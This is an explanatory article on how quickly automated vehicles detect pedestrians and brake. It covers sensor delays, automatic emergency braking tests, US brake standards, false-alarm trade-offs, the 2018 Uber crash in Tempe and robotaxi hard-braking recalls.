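A child running out from behind a van at 3 metres per second moves 30 centimetres between frames if the sensor records ten frames per second. The first frame may show only a hand and a shoe, which the detector could easily miss. If the first clear detection comes two frames later, 200 ms have passed before confirmation can begin. A faster computer would not shorten this delay, because the child was not yet in full view.

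An automated vehicle can brake for a child in its lane without identifying them as a child, since any solid object there is a reason to brake. Before the child enters the lane, the vehicle's response depends on predicting whether they will, and a child who is about to run may look much like one who is waiting. Designers can make the vehicle brake on weaker evidence, but it will then brake more often for hazards that are not there.

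Comparisons between computing delay and human response time favour the machine. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* compares the 277 ms software latency of a driverless racing car with typical driver reaction times of 600 to 700 ms. The drivers' times include recognising the hazard and moving a foot. The 277 ms is the time data take to pass through the software once, so it excludes any further rounds of data the software needs to recognise something unexpected.

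Pedestrian detectors have been worse at finding children than adults. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), tested eight research detectors on street photographs in which they had labelled about 20,000 people by age group. The proportion of children the detectors missed was about 20% higher than the proportion of adults. Children are smaller, so they take up fewer pixels at the same distance. The result is several years old and comes from single photographs, whereas a robotaxi combines several sensors over many frames, so it does not show how often a current robotaxi misses a child. It is still a good reason to test how well vehicles detect children separately from adults.

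*Sensor Fusion* (Schoettle, 2017), a comparison of human and machine sensing, rates lidar and radar as good in the dark, cameras as fair and human eyes as poor. Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so they do not depend on street lights or headlights. A robotaxi with lidar, radar and cameras should therefore lose less of its ability to detect pedestrians at night than a car that relies on cameras. Once it detects a pedestrian, the robotaxi still has to predict what they will do.

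### Track tests of automatic emergency braking

Track tests measure the whole response from outside, including recognition. For *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems* (Taylor, 2024), a British crash investigator tested ten cars from model years 2019 to 2022. An adult dummy moved at walking pace from behind a fence into the path of a car travelling at 20 or 30 mph, and the driver did not brake. The dummy came into view 1.4 to 1.8 seconds before the car would have hit it.

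Taylor measured response time from when half of the dummy was visible to when the car reached its peak deceleration. The median was 1.17 seconds. The fastest 10% of responses took 0.88 seconds or less, and the slowest 10% took 1.50 seconds or more. The cars differed widely. The BMW iX averaged about 0.87 seconds, while the Volkswagen Golf averaged between 1.45 and 1.90 seconds, depending on its speed and the side from which the dummy came. Taylor found no clear difference between cars that used only cameras and those that also had radar.

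These times include brake build-up, so they are longer than response times as defined here. The cars typically lost 1.8 mph before they reached peak deceleration. If the deceleration rose steadily to 0.8 g, the build-up took about 0.2 seconds. The median car would then have started braking roughly one second after the dummy was half visible. This is slower than the 0.63 seconds that Engström and colleagues' formula gives for an attentive driver in an abrupt emergency, but quicker than Green's 1.5 seconds for a surprise. However, the times are measured from different points, because part of the dummy was visible before Taylor began timing.

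The percentiles also exclude the 12 of 207 valid runs in which the car did not brake at all. All 12 involved the Golf, which braked in only 53% of its runs, or the Land Rover Discovery Sport, which braked in 79%. Counting these failures as the slowest responses would raise the 90th percentile from 1.50 to about 1.65 seconds. Taylor tested only one car of each model and suggests that a fault such as a badly calibrated camera could explain the failures.

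Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a poor guide to how quickly a robotaxi responds, because it may not brake until only full braking can prevent a crash, as Taylor notes. A robotaxi has no driver to wait for, and it usually has more sensors and computing power.

Taylor used an adult dummy in dry daylight. In 2019, the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four cars with both child and adult dummies at 20 mph. The cars hit a child dummy that ran out from between two parked cars in 89% of runs, and an adult dummy crossing in daylight in 60%. The child dummy's route was harder, so the difference does not show the effect of size alone. AAA also found the braking systems ineffective at night. The tested cars are now seven years old.

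Newer tests, including the US government's preliminary tests of 2025 models, suggest that darkness is still a problem. In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published a test in which three cars approached an adult dummy at 25 mph at night. A Subaru avoided it in all but one run, while a Honda and a Mazda hit it in more than 80% of theirs. The Honda did not slow down when the dummy wore reflective strips, which are supposed to make people easier to see.

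IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. FMVSS 127, the stricter federal standard, does not specify a response time. A car passes if it avoids the test dummy, whether by responding sooner or braking harder.

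In one of the standard's tests, a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars while the test car travels at up to 50 km/h (31 mph). That test takes place in daylight, and the tests in darkness use adult dummies. A car could therefore meet the standard without having to stop for a child at night.

FMVSS 127 is not yet in force. The US Department of Transportation issued it in 2024, and on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed the two-year delay, which would give small manufacturers until September 2032 to comply. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, so the original deadlines stand for now.

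NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". The agency has asked for evidence on whether the requirements are practicable and on the risks of unexpected braking. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. The group found the delay especially puzzling because the same department is speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

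### What robotaxi companies publish

No robotaxi company appears to have published how long its cars take to start braking after a pedestrian becomes visible. Waymo (2022) described how it compares its cars with NIEON in simulated and staged emergencies, but gave no response time in milliseconds. The 150 ms that Waymo has published for its remote assistance is a network delay unrelated to braking.

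Zoox has published a safety case, a structured argument that its robotaxi is safe enough to operate. According to *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (CleanTechnica, 2026), the robotaxi must perform at least as well as "nominal human drivers" in simulations of rare emergencies. This test measures the outcome, so outsiders cannot learn from it how quickly the robotaxi responds.

Studies have sometimes relied on estimates of how quickly automated vehicles respond. Schoettle compared stopping distances using response times of 0.5 seconds for an automated vehicle in good conditions and 0.75 seconds in poor ones. For human drivers, the figures were 1.6 and 2.5 seconds, taken from published research. Schoettle could not find enough published data on automated vehicles, so their figures came from conversations with people who knew the technology. The resulting stopping distances are therefore not evidence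 that machines respond faster, because the calculation assumed that they do.

California's disengagement reports are another misleading source. A disengagement occurs when a test vehicle stops driving itself and a person takes over. The state requires companies that test automated vehicles on its roads to report disengagements every year, and the early reports had to include the person's reaction time. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, found that it averaged 0.83 seconds.

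Disengagement reaction time is the time a human test driver takes to regain manual control, not the response time of the automated vehicle. Dinges and Durisek (2019), in *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time*, analysed the disengagement reports for 2015 to 2017 and compared them with studies of how quickly people brake in cars and on motorcycles. The test drivers were supervising an automated vehicle and expected to intervene, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary driver would respond to a pedestrian.

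## Brakes, tyres and how hard a car can slow

Brakes slow the wheels, and friction between the tyres and the road slows the car. An automated vehicle can brake earlier than a human driver or build up brake pressure faster, but the available grip limits how hard either can brake.

### The limit set by the tyres

On a level road, the largest possible friction force is the car's weight multiplied by the coefficient of friction, a number that describes how well the tyres grip the surface. A heavier car has more grip but also needs more force to slow down. The two effects cancel out, which leaves:

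a_max = μ·g

Here a_max is the maximum deceleration, μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a coefficient of 0.8, no driver can slow the car at more than 0.8 g.

The table gives typical limits for ordinary car tyres. The distances assume full braking throughout and leave out the response time.

| Surface | Typical limit | Braking distance from 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
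| Dry asphalt | 0.8–1.0 g | 6–8 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.5–0.7 g | 9–13 m |
| Packed snow | 0.2–0.3 g | 21–32 m |
| Ice | 0.05–0.15 g | 42–127 m |

On ice, a quick response helps much less than a low speed. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead and the tyres allow only 0.1 g of deceleration, a machine that responds in 0.5 seconds can stop in time from about 11 mph, and a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds can stop from about 9 mph. On a dry road at 0.8 g, the limits are 27 and 17 mph.

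A tyre grips best when it turns slightly more slowly than it would if rolling freely. If the driver presses the brake too hard, the wheel locks and the tyre slides, which usually reduces grip and stops the driver from steering. To prevent this, an anti-lock braking system (ABS) measures how fast the wheels are turning. When a wheel is about to lock, the system briefly reduces the pressure on its brake and then restores it, many times a second if necessary.

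With ABS, a driver does not need to judge precisely how hard to press the pedal. In the US government brake tests described in *Consumer Braking Information*, some early brake applications reached 450 pounds of pedal force, four times the target. The extra force did not change the stopping distance because ABS had taken control of the brakes.

An automated vehicle's minimum braking distance is therefore no shorter than that of the same car driven by a human who brakes fully at once. If a robotaxi brakes in a shorter distance than an older car in a test, better tyres may be the reason.

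### How quickly the brakes reach full force

A machine saves the time a driver needs to move a foot between the pedals. In the simulator experiment where a car pulled out at a junction, drivers took about 0.2 seconds longer to brake than to lift off the accelerator or steer. At 25 mph, a car travels 2.2 metres in that time. This saving is part of the response time, so a comparison that uses the machine's shorter response time already includes it.

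The time brakes take to build up pressure depends on their design. In a conventional hydraulic system, the pedal pushes fluid towards the wheels, and a booster that runs on engine vacuum multiplies the force. An electric booster uses a motor instead. In an electrohydraulic brake-by-wire system, an electronic signal tells a motor or pump to build up the pressure. Heavy trucks use compressed air, which takes longer to travel through the pipes and fill the brake chambers.

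The next table uses typical build-up times. The last column assumes that deceleration rises steadily to 0.8 g.

| Brake system | Build-up time | Travel at a constant 25 mph | Added to the stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric booster or electrohydraulic | 0.15 s | 1.7 m | 0.8 m |
| Conventional hydraulic | 0.3 s | 3.4 m | 1.6 m |
| Truck air brakes | 0.5 s | 5.6 m | 2.7 m |

The added distance is about half the distance the car travels while the pressure rises, because the car is already slowing during that time. The truck figure is probably too low, since air brakes may produce almost no braking until the air arrives, and few loaded trucks can reach 0.8 g. US rules allow 0.45 seconds from the first movement of the pedal for the pressure in a truck's brake chambers to reach 60 pounds per square inch, which is below full pressure.

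Published times for car brakes also vary, from about 0.2 seconds in Taylor's tests to 0.75 seconds in the pedestrian collision model described earlier.

Small differences in build-up time can determine whether a car hits a pedestrian. In the earlier example, a car at 25 mph responded in 0.5 seconds and stopped 1.5 metres short of a pedestrian, assuming instant full braking. With a build-up time of 0.3 seconds, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 4 mph. With 0.15 seconds, it would stop 0.6 metres short.

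Many ordinary cars also have electric boosters, so their drivers get the same faster build-up. A computer has the further advantage that it can command full braking from the first instant. If a driver going 25 mph brakes at only 0.3 g for the first half-second and then at 0.8 g, the braking distance is 3.3 metres longer than with 0.8 g throughout. This is twice the distance that a conventional hydraulic build-up adds.

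### How hard people brake in an emergency

Many drivers never use all the braking their car can provide. According to AASHTO's road design guide, most drivers brake harder than about 0.46 g when they have to stop for an unexpected object, and about 90% brake harder than 0.35 g. A driver who brakes at 0.46 g needs about 14 metres to stop from 25 mph, 6 metres more than at 0.8 g. A car at that speed covers 6 metres in about half a second, so braking at 0.46 g instead of 0.8 g can add as much stopping distance as responding half a second late.

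Brake assist, which adds pressure when it detects an emergency push on the pedal, is meant to correct this. *Human Performance Evaluation of Light Vehicle Brake Assist Systems* (Fitch, Blanco and colleagues, 2010), a study for NHTSA, tested whether it works with ordinary drivers. Sixty-four people drove a 2006 Mercedes-Benz or a 2007 Volvo along a test track at 45 mph. Without warning, an inflatable barricade appeared across the whole road.

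Only 11 of the 64 drivers stopped for the barricade, and none triggered brake assist. When they drove at the barricade again, expecting it, three triggered it. The researchers then showed the drivers how to make a hard stop and had them practise it repeatedly. After the demonstration, only 18 drivers (28%) triggered the system.

Fitch and colleagues compared stops by the same drivers with brake assist active and with it disabled, to separate the system's effect from differences between drivers. Stops were on average 1.43 feet (0.44 metres) shorter with the system active, but the difference was not statistically significant (standard error 1.19 feet). Two drivers shortened their stops by more than 10 feet.

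When a mechanical device pressed the Mercedes's pedal just hard enough to approach the system's threshold, brake assist shortened the stop by 20.2 feet (6.2 metres), much more than the average gain among drivers. When the device pressed as hard as it could, the gain was only 0.1 feet. The average gain among drivers was probably small because those who pressed hard enough to trigger the system were already close to full braking. Drivers who pressed more gently had more to gain but did not trigger it.

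Fitch and colleagues' distances also show how well people can brake once they know what to do. In the repeated stops, drivers took about 74 feet to stop from 45 mph without brake assist, an average deceleration of about 0.92 g. In three stops at the expected barricade before the demonstration, the Volvo took about 95 feet, or 0.71 g. The averages include only stops in which ABS activated, so they leave out the gentlest braking. They also come from a dry track and cars now about 20 years old, and newer brake-assist systems may be easier to trigger.

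Unlike brake assist, automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects the hazard with sensors and does not rely on the driver pressing the pedal hard. Fitch and colleagues expected such systems to offer more than brake assist, because a car at 45 mph travels 99 feet during a driver's 1.5-second response, before brake assist can act.

AEB can therefore remove much of an automated vehicle's advantage in braking force, if it recognises the pedestrian in time. A study that compares robotaxis with all cars on the road will include many drivers without AEB. A robotaxi's advantage over the driver of a new car will depend more on when braking starts.

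### What the US brake standard measures

The US federal brake standard for cars and light trucks, FMVSS 135, dates from 1995. The government's regularly updated online copy, eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, defines stopping distance as the distance travelled from the moment force is applied to the brake control until the car stops, so it excludes the distance covered while the driver responds. In the main test, a car must stop from 100 km/h (62 mph) within 70 metres.

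The tester makes six attempts, and the car passes if it stops within 70 metres in at least one. The pedal force may not exceed 500 newtons, about 112 pounds. The test surface has a peak friction coefficient of 1.02, measured with a reference tyre. Full use of that grip would stop a car in about 39 metres, so the 70-metre limit is a minimum standard, and cars that meet it can differ widely in stopping distance.

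For cars that cannot reach 100 km/h, the standard gives a formula:

S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

S is the stopping distance in metres and V is the test speed in km/h. The first term is the distance the car travels in 0.36 seconds at its initial speed, which allows time for the braking force to build up. The second term corresponds to a steady deceleration of about 0.66 g. For example, at 25 mph the formula gives 13.7 metres.

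This distance does not include how far the car travels while its driver or automated system recognises a hazard. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond travels another 16.8 metres before braking, for a total of 30.5 metres. Two automated vehicles with the same brakes would get the same result under FMVSS 135 even if one took a second longer to recognise a pedestrian.

### The proposal to drop the brake pedal

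FMVSS 135 requires a foot control for the main brakes. NHTSA (2019) used this requirement as its first example of a rule that was an obstacle to building cars without pedals. On 26 June 2026, the agency published a proposal to limit the requirement to vehicles with manual driving controls. A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals would still have to meet the existing rules.

NHTSA's proposal would leave the stopping distances unchanged. For a car without a brake pedal, measurement would begin when the automated driving system sends its electronic brake command, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The measured distance would therefore include how far the car travels before the brakes respond to the command, but not how far it travels while the system detects a pedestrian and decides to brake.

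According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, the update ensures that automated vehicles can physically stop when commanded, and the agency is developing separate requirements for how they drive. The law firm Sidley notes in its summary, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, that the proposal does not address whether a vehicle brakes appropriately in a particular situation.

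A brake test is harder to define for a car without a pedal. Testers can measure how hard a foot or a machine presses a pedal, but an automated driving system might request a deceleration, a braking torque or a position of the part that pushes the brake fluid. Ganesh Shete, a vehicle safety specialist, pointed out in Automotive Testing Technology International in August 2026 that the industry has not agreed which signal is equivalent to a human panic stop. NHTSA would let each manufacturer specify the signal. Shete also asked how to test brakes that fade as they heat up, since the software may add pressure to compensate and so hide the weakness of the hardware.

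The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. According to *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said at a recent workshop that engineers and lawyers were working on the final rules for vehicles without manual controls and hoped to issue them soon. Until then, the pedal requirement remains in force, although manufacturers can apply for exemptions.

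The delay matters most to companies whose cars have no pedals. Popa (2026), in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, named Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox's robotaxi as vehicles that would benefit. Tesla certified the Cybercab itself without applying for an exemption, and in September 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into its grounds for certification. Tesla had until 30 October to reply, and no outcome was public by early December. By then Tesla had extended the service from Austin to Dallas and planned to open in Miami on 10 December.

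NHTSA is also working with an SAE affiliate on a first federal standard for how automated vehicles drive. The planned tests use movable vehicles and dummy pedestrians to recreate traffic situations, and the agency has already run pilot tests with several companies at junctions. Unlike FMVSS 135, such tests could penalise a vehicle that recognises a pedestrian too late.

### Objections and backup braking

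NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period on the pedal proposal by 30 days, to 26 August. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in the United States and Canada, urged the agency to keep manual brakes. AAMVA (2026) argued that passengers and emergency crews need a way to control a vehicle, especially one that has stopped working. It also wanted NHTSA to settle how a passenger's stop button would interact with the automated driving system before removing the pedal.

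In its proposal, NHTSA takes no position for now on how a passenger should be able to tell the vehicle to stop, or on how the vehicle should respond. The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* criticised the agency for not using the occasion to require some kind of failsafe. One argument for removing the pedal is that a passenger could press it by accident and interfere with the automated driving system.

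A brake pedal or stop button would do little to protect a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead, because a car at 25 mph covers that distance in 1.3 seconds and a passenger may not be watching the road. Manual controls would be more useful in slower emergencies, such as when a robotaxi keeps driving towards a fire scene.

The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, which represents transport unions, asked NHTSA in its *NHTSA FMVSS 135 TTD Comments* (2026) to withdraw the proposal and set enforceable safety standards for automated vehicles before companies deploy them. It cited a July 2026 letter from NHTSA that described robotaxis driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. A brake test would not have caught those failures, because they concern what the vehicles recognise and decide.

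Removing the brake pedal also removes a mechanical backup. In many cars with power-assisted brakes, the driver can still stop the car by pressing harder if the assistance fails. A car without a pedal needs another way to apply the brakes, with a power supply that the same fault cannot disable.

FMVSS 135 already limits how much braking a car may lose when a part fails. The table shows the main limits, each calculated from its formula at 25 mph. The deceleration figures exclude the 0.36-second allowance.

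| Condition | Limit from 100 km/h | Equivalent deceleration | Distance from 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal brakes | 70 m | 0.66 g | 13.7 m |
| ABS failed | 85 m | 0.52 g | 16.2 m |
| One brake circuit or the power unit failed | 168 m | 0.25 g | 29.6 m |

A car that only just meets the last of these limits can still come to a controlled stop, but it offers a pedestrian little protection. If it brakes at 0.25 g after a 0.5-second response, it will hit someone 15 metres ahead at about 20 mph. An automated vehicle that detects such a fault therefore needs to slow down or stop before an emergency arises.

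The proposal would require a brake warning light that passengers in every seat can see. The light could help them decide whether to start or continue a journey, but they could not take over the braking. The proposal would also let manufacturers use a non-friction parking brake, such as a mechanical lock on the drivetrain. Such a lock can hold a stationary car but is not designed to slow a moving one, so the main brakes would have to include the backup for an emergency stop.

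Remote staff could not provide that backup either, because the proposal would require systems on board the vehicle to control the brakes and would rule out designs that depend on outside commands. AAMVA agreed that remote braking should not be the only method. An onboard backup would not help if the automated driving system never sent a brake command. Zoox's separate collision checker is one safeguard against that failure.

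## False alarms and the cost of braking too readily

A vehicle that brakes on weaker evidence responds sooner but makes more needless stops, known as false-alarm or phantom braking. Carmakers acknowledge that AEB sometimes mistakes debris, reflections or overhead gantries for obstacles, according to The Connexion's *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’*, a report on sudden braking on a motorway near Lyon. Waiting for more evidence prevents many false alarms but uses up part of the time that a machine saves over a human driver.

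### How much evidence to wait for

*Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), a simulator study with 48 participants, notes that making a system more sensitive reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms. *Phantom braking in automated vehicles* analyses the problem with signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. It describes phantom braking as a by-product of designing a vehicle to avoid crashes ahead of it, even at the risk of being hit from behind.

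If designers could put a cost on each kind of error, the best threshold would follow. The vehicle should brake when:

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If failing to brake for a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle should brake whenever the probability that the hazard is real exceeds 1%. Of the stops it makes right at that threshold, 99 in 100 will be needless. A cautious vehicle will therefore produce some false alarms even if its designers have chosen the threshold well.

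Tracking software often accepts a detection only after it appears in several consecutive frames. Suppose a detector records ten frames per second and falsely reports a pedestrian in the car's path in one frame out of every 1,000. Suppose also that errors in different frames are independent. The detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the number of false alarms per hour is 36,000 × 0.001ⁿ, where n is the number of consecutive frames required.

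| Frames that must agree | False alarms | Added delay | Added distance at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 an hour | none | none |
| 2 | 1 every 28 hours | 0.1 s | 1.1 m |
| 3 | 1 every 28,000 hours | 0.2 s | 2.2 m |

Requiring a second frame makes the car usable, but it may not be enough. If a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once every 1,000 hours, the two-frame rule still causes 36 needless stops for each necessary one. Requiring a third frame eliminates almost all of the needless stops.

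The extra 2.2 metres can still determine whether the car hits someone. In the earlier example, a car at 25 mph responded in 0.5 seconds and stopped 1.5 metres short of a pedestrian who stepped out 15 metres ahead. An extra delay of 0.1 seconds would reduce that gap to about 30 centimetres, and an extra delay of 0.2 seconds would cause the car to hit the pedestrian at about 8 mph.

Unlike the errors in the table, real errors can persist, as when a reflection or a drifting bag causes false detections for many frames in a row. If half of all false detections carried over from each frame to the next, the three-frame rule would still leave nine false alarms an hour. A different kind of sensor helps more in such cases. For example, a shadow may look solid in a camera image, but lidar will detect nothing there.

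Detectors also miss real pedestrians in some frames, which lengthens the wait for consecutive detections. If the detector finds a half-hidden child in only 70% of frames, getting three detections in a row takes about half a second longer on average than getting one. The car travels 5.5 metres in that time.

One compromise is to brake gently while the software waits for confirmation. Braking at 0.3 g during the 0.2-second wait would recover about 0.9 metres of the 2.2 metres lost, and a false alarm would cause only a brief tug.

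### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 that was driving itself, with a test operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software did, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

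| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
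| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. By the time it identified an emergency, 4.4 seconds after the first detection, the car was about 22 metres from her.

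The software then waited another second. Uber had programmed this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when it began.

The software did not brake hard when the second ended. Uber had limited automatic braking to 0.71 g, although the car could manage about 0.92 g on that road. If braking within the limit could no longer prevent a collision, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, and she took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

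A rough estimate from NTSB's figures suggests that removing the delay would have done little unless Uber had also let the car brake more abruptly. If the car had braked at 0.71 g as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph. But Uber had limited the rise in deceleration to 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g. With that limit in place, braking a second earlier would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

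The Volvo's own AEB might have prevented the death, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its AEB would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but in a British track test, the same model also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

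The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little to stop operators from becoming complacent. Uber had deliberately restricted the system's braking and relied on the operator to make up for it, but people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures.

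After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the car brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable, and made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. Better recognition can reduce both missed hazards and false alarms, whereas changing the threshold for braking reduces one only by increasing the other.

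### Investigations of unexpected hard braking

NHTSA has also investigated automated vehicles for braking too readily. In December 2022, it opened an inquiry into Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. According to the opening notice, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, in three early reports a Cruise car braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind, and the road user then ran into the car. Braking made the collision more likely.

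NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), which closed the inquiry, records 7,632 hard-braking events. That total includes every stop above certain thresholds, whether or not it was appropriate, so it is not a count of false alarms. NHTSA concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Cruise recalled the software in August 2024, saying the cars could brake unexpectedly if they wrongly predicted the path of a road user following closely or responded to a risk ahead that was not real.

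Zoox had a similar problem on a smaller scale. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking had contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. In its recall of March 2025, Zoox said its software might have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". The company had updated all 258 vehicles by November 2024. In both cases NHTSA closed the inquiry after the company presented data showing that the updates had reduced or resolved the problem.

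The injuries show that false alarms can hurt the same kinds of road user that braking readily is meant to protect. A cyclist or motorcyclist who runs into the back of a car has no bodywork to protect them. *Phantom braking in automated vehicles* describes a cycling simulator that Delft University of Technology researchers built to study this situation, but their exploratory test had only one participant.

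NHTSA opened a separate investigation in February 2022 into Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. By May, it knew of more than 750 incidents of unintended sudden braking, according to Automotive Fleet. Human drivers were supervising these cars, so the figure is weak evidence about robotaxis. It also cannot be compared with Cruise's 7,632, which came from applying thresholds to vehicle data.

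### Why drivers rarely override a false alarm

In a supervised car, the driver can in principle cancel a needless stop by pressing the accelerator. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) tested whether people do this. In a German driving simulator, 32 people used an assistance system that steered and controlled speed, with a target of 100 km/h (62 mph). A vehicle ahead moved into a turning lane while a truck followed the participant's car. The AEB wrongly classified the turning vehicle as an obstacle, sounded a warning and braked at about 0.5 g.

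Only seven of the 32 participants pressed the accelerator before the car stopped. Of the other 25, nine did not move their right foot, seven pressed the brake, and nine put their foot on the accelerator without pressing it. Half of the participants had experience with driver assistance and had read instructions on how to override the system, but they did no better than the rest.

Even the people who succeeded took an average of 0.82 seconds to start moving their foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the pedal. A car braking at that rate from 100 km/h would lose about 34 km/h (21 mph) in those 1.91 seconds. Hesitating was reasonable, because a driver who hears a collision warning has to be sure that nothing is there before accelerating. The average comes from only seven people, and all the participants were between 24 and 46 years old.

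A robotaxi has no driver to correct a false alarm, so its software has to cancel the braking. The driver behind still has to react to any slowing that has already happened.

### Do abrupt stops lead to rear-end crashes?

A harder stop leaves the following driver less room. If both cars are travelling at the same speed, the follower needs a gap of roughly:

gap = v·t + v²/(2a_f) − v²/(2a_l)

Here v is the speed of both cars, t is the following driver's response time, and a_f and a_l are the decelerations of the following and leading cars. Suppose the follower takes 1.25 seconds to respond, Green's value for unexpected brake lights, and then brakes at 0.46 g. At 25 mph, the follower needs a gap of about 7 metres if the leading car brakes at 0.3 g, but about 20 metres if it brakes at 0.8 g. A needless emergency stop can therefore cause a rear-end collision even when the following driver has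 left enough room for ordinary braking.

Crash records do not show that Waymo's cars get hit from behind more often than other cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. It counted crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
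|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Hit the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |

Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often per mile, but with only 13 crashes, the difference could be due to chance. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

Waymo's car was the one in front in 13 of these 15 crashes. That proportion is high mainly because Waymo's cars so rarely hit anyone else, so it does not show that their braking surprises the drivers behind. According to NTSB, other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of 37 incidents before the Tempe crash. Without mileage and a human comparison, this also does not show whether the cars braked too readily.

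The IIHS comparison does not isolate abrupt stops either, so Waymo's cars might brake suddenly more often than human drivers but avoid rear-end crashes in other ways. Teoh and colleagues excluded motorways but did not have the mileage data to adjust for speed limits. They also relied on company descriptions of each crash, which often lacked detail.

Their review of all the robotaxi companies does suggest that some automated vehicles contributed to being hit. Among the rear-end crashes serious enough to report, the automated vehicle ran into another vehicle in about 6% but was probably the main contributor in 13%, so in at least some of these crashes the researchers put most of the responsibility on an automated vehicle that was hit from behind.

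### Fault and causation

A collision in Denver on 27 August 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge a sudden stop. An empty Waymo stopped at a junction without a marked crosswalk. According to Waymo's account in Axios' *Poll* (2026), it was yielding to a pedestrian when a third vehicle hit the car behind and pushed it into the robotaxi. Nobody was seriously injured.

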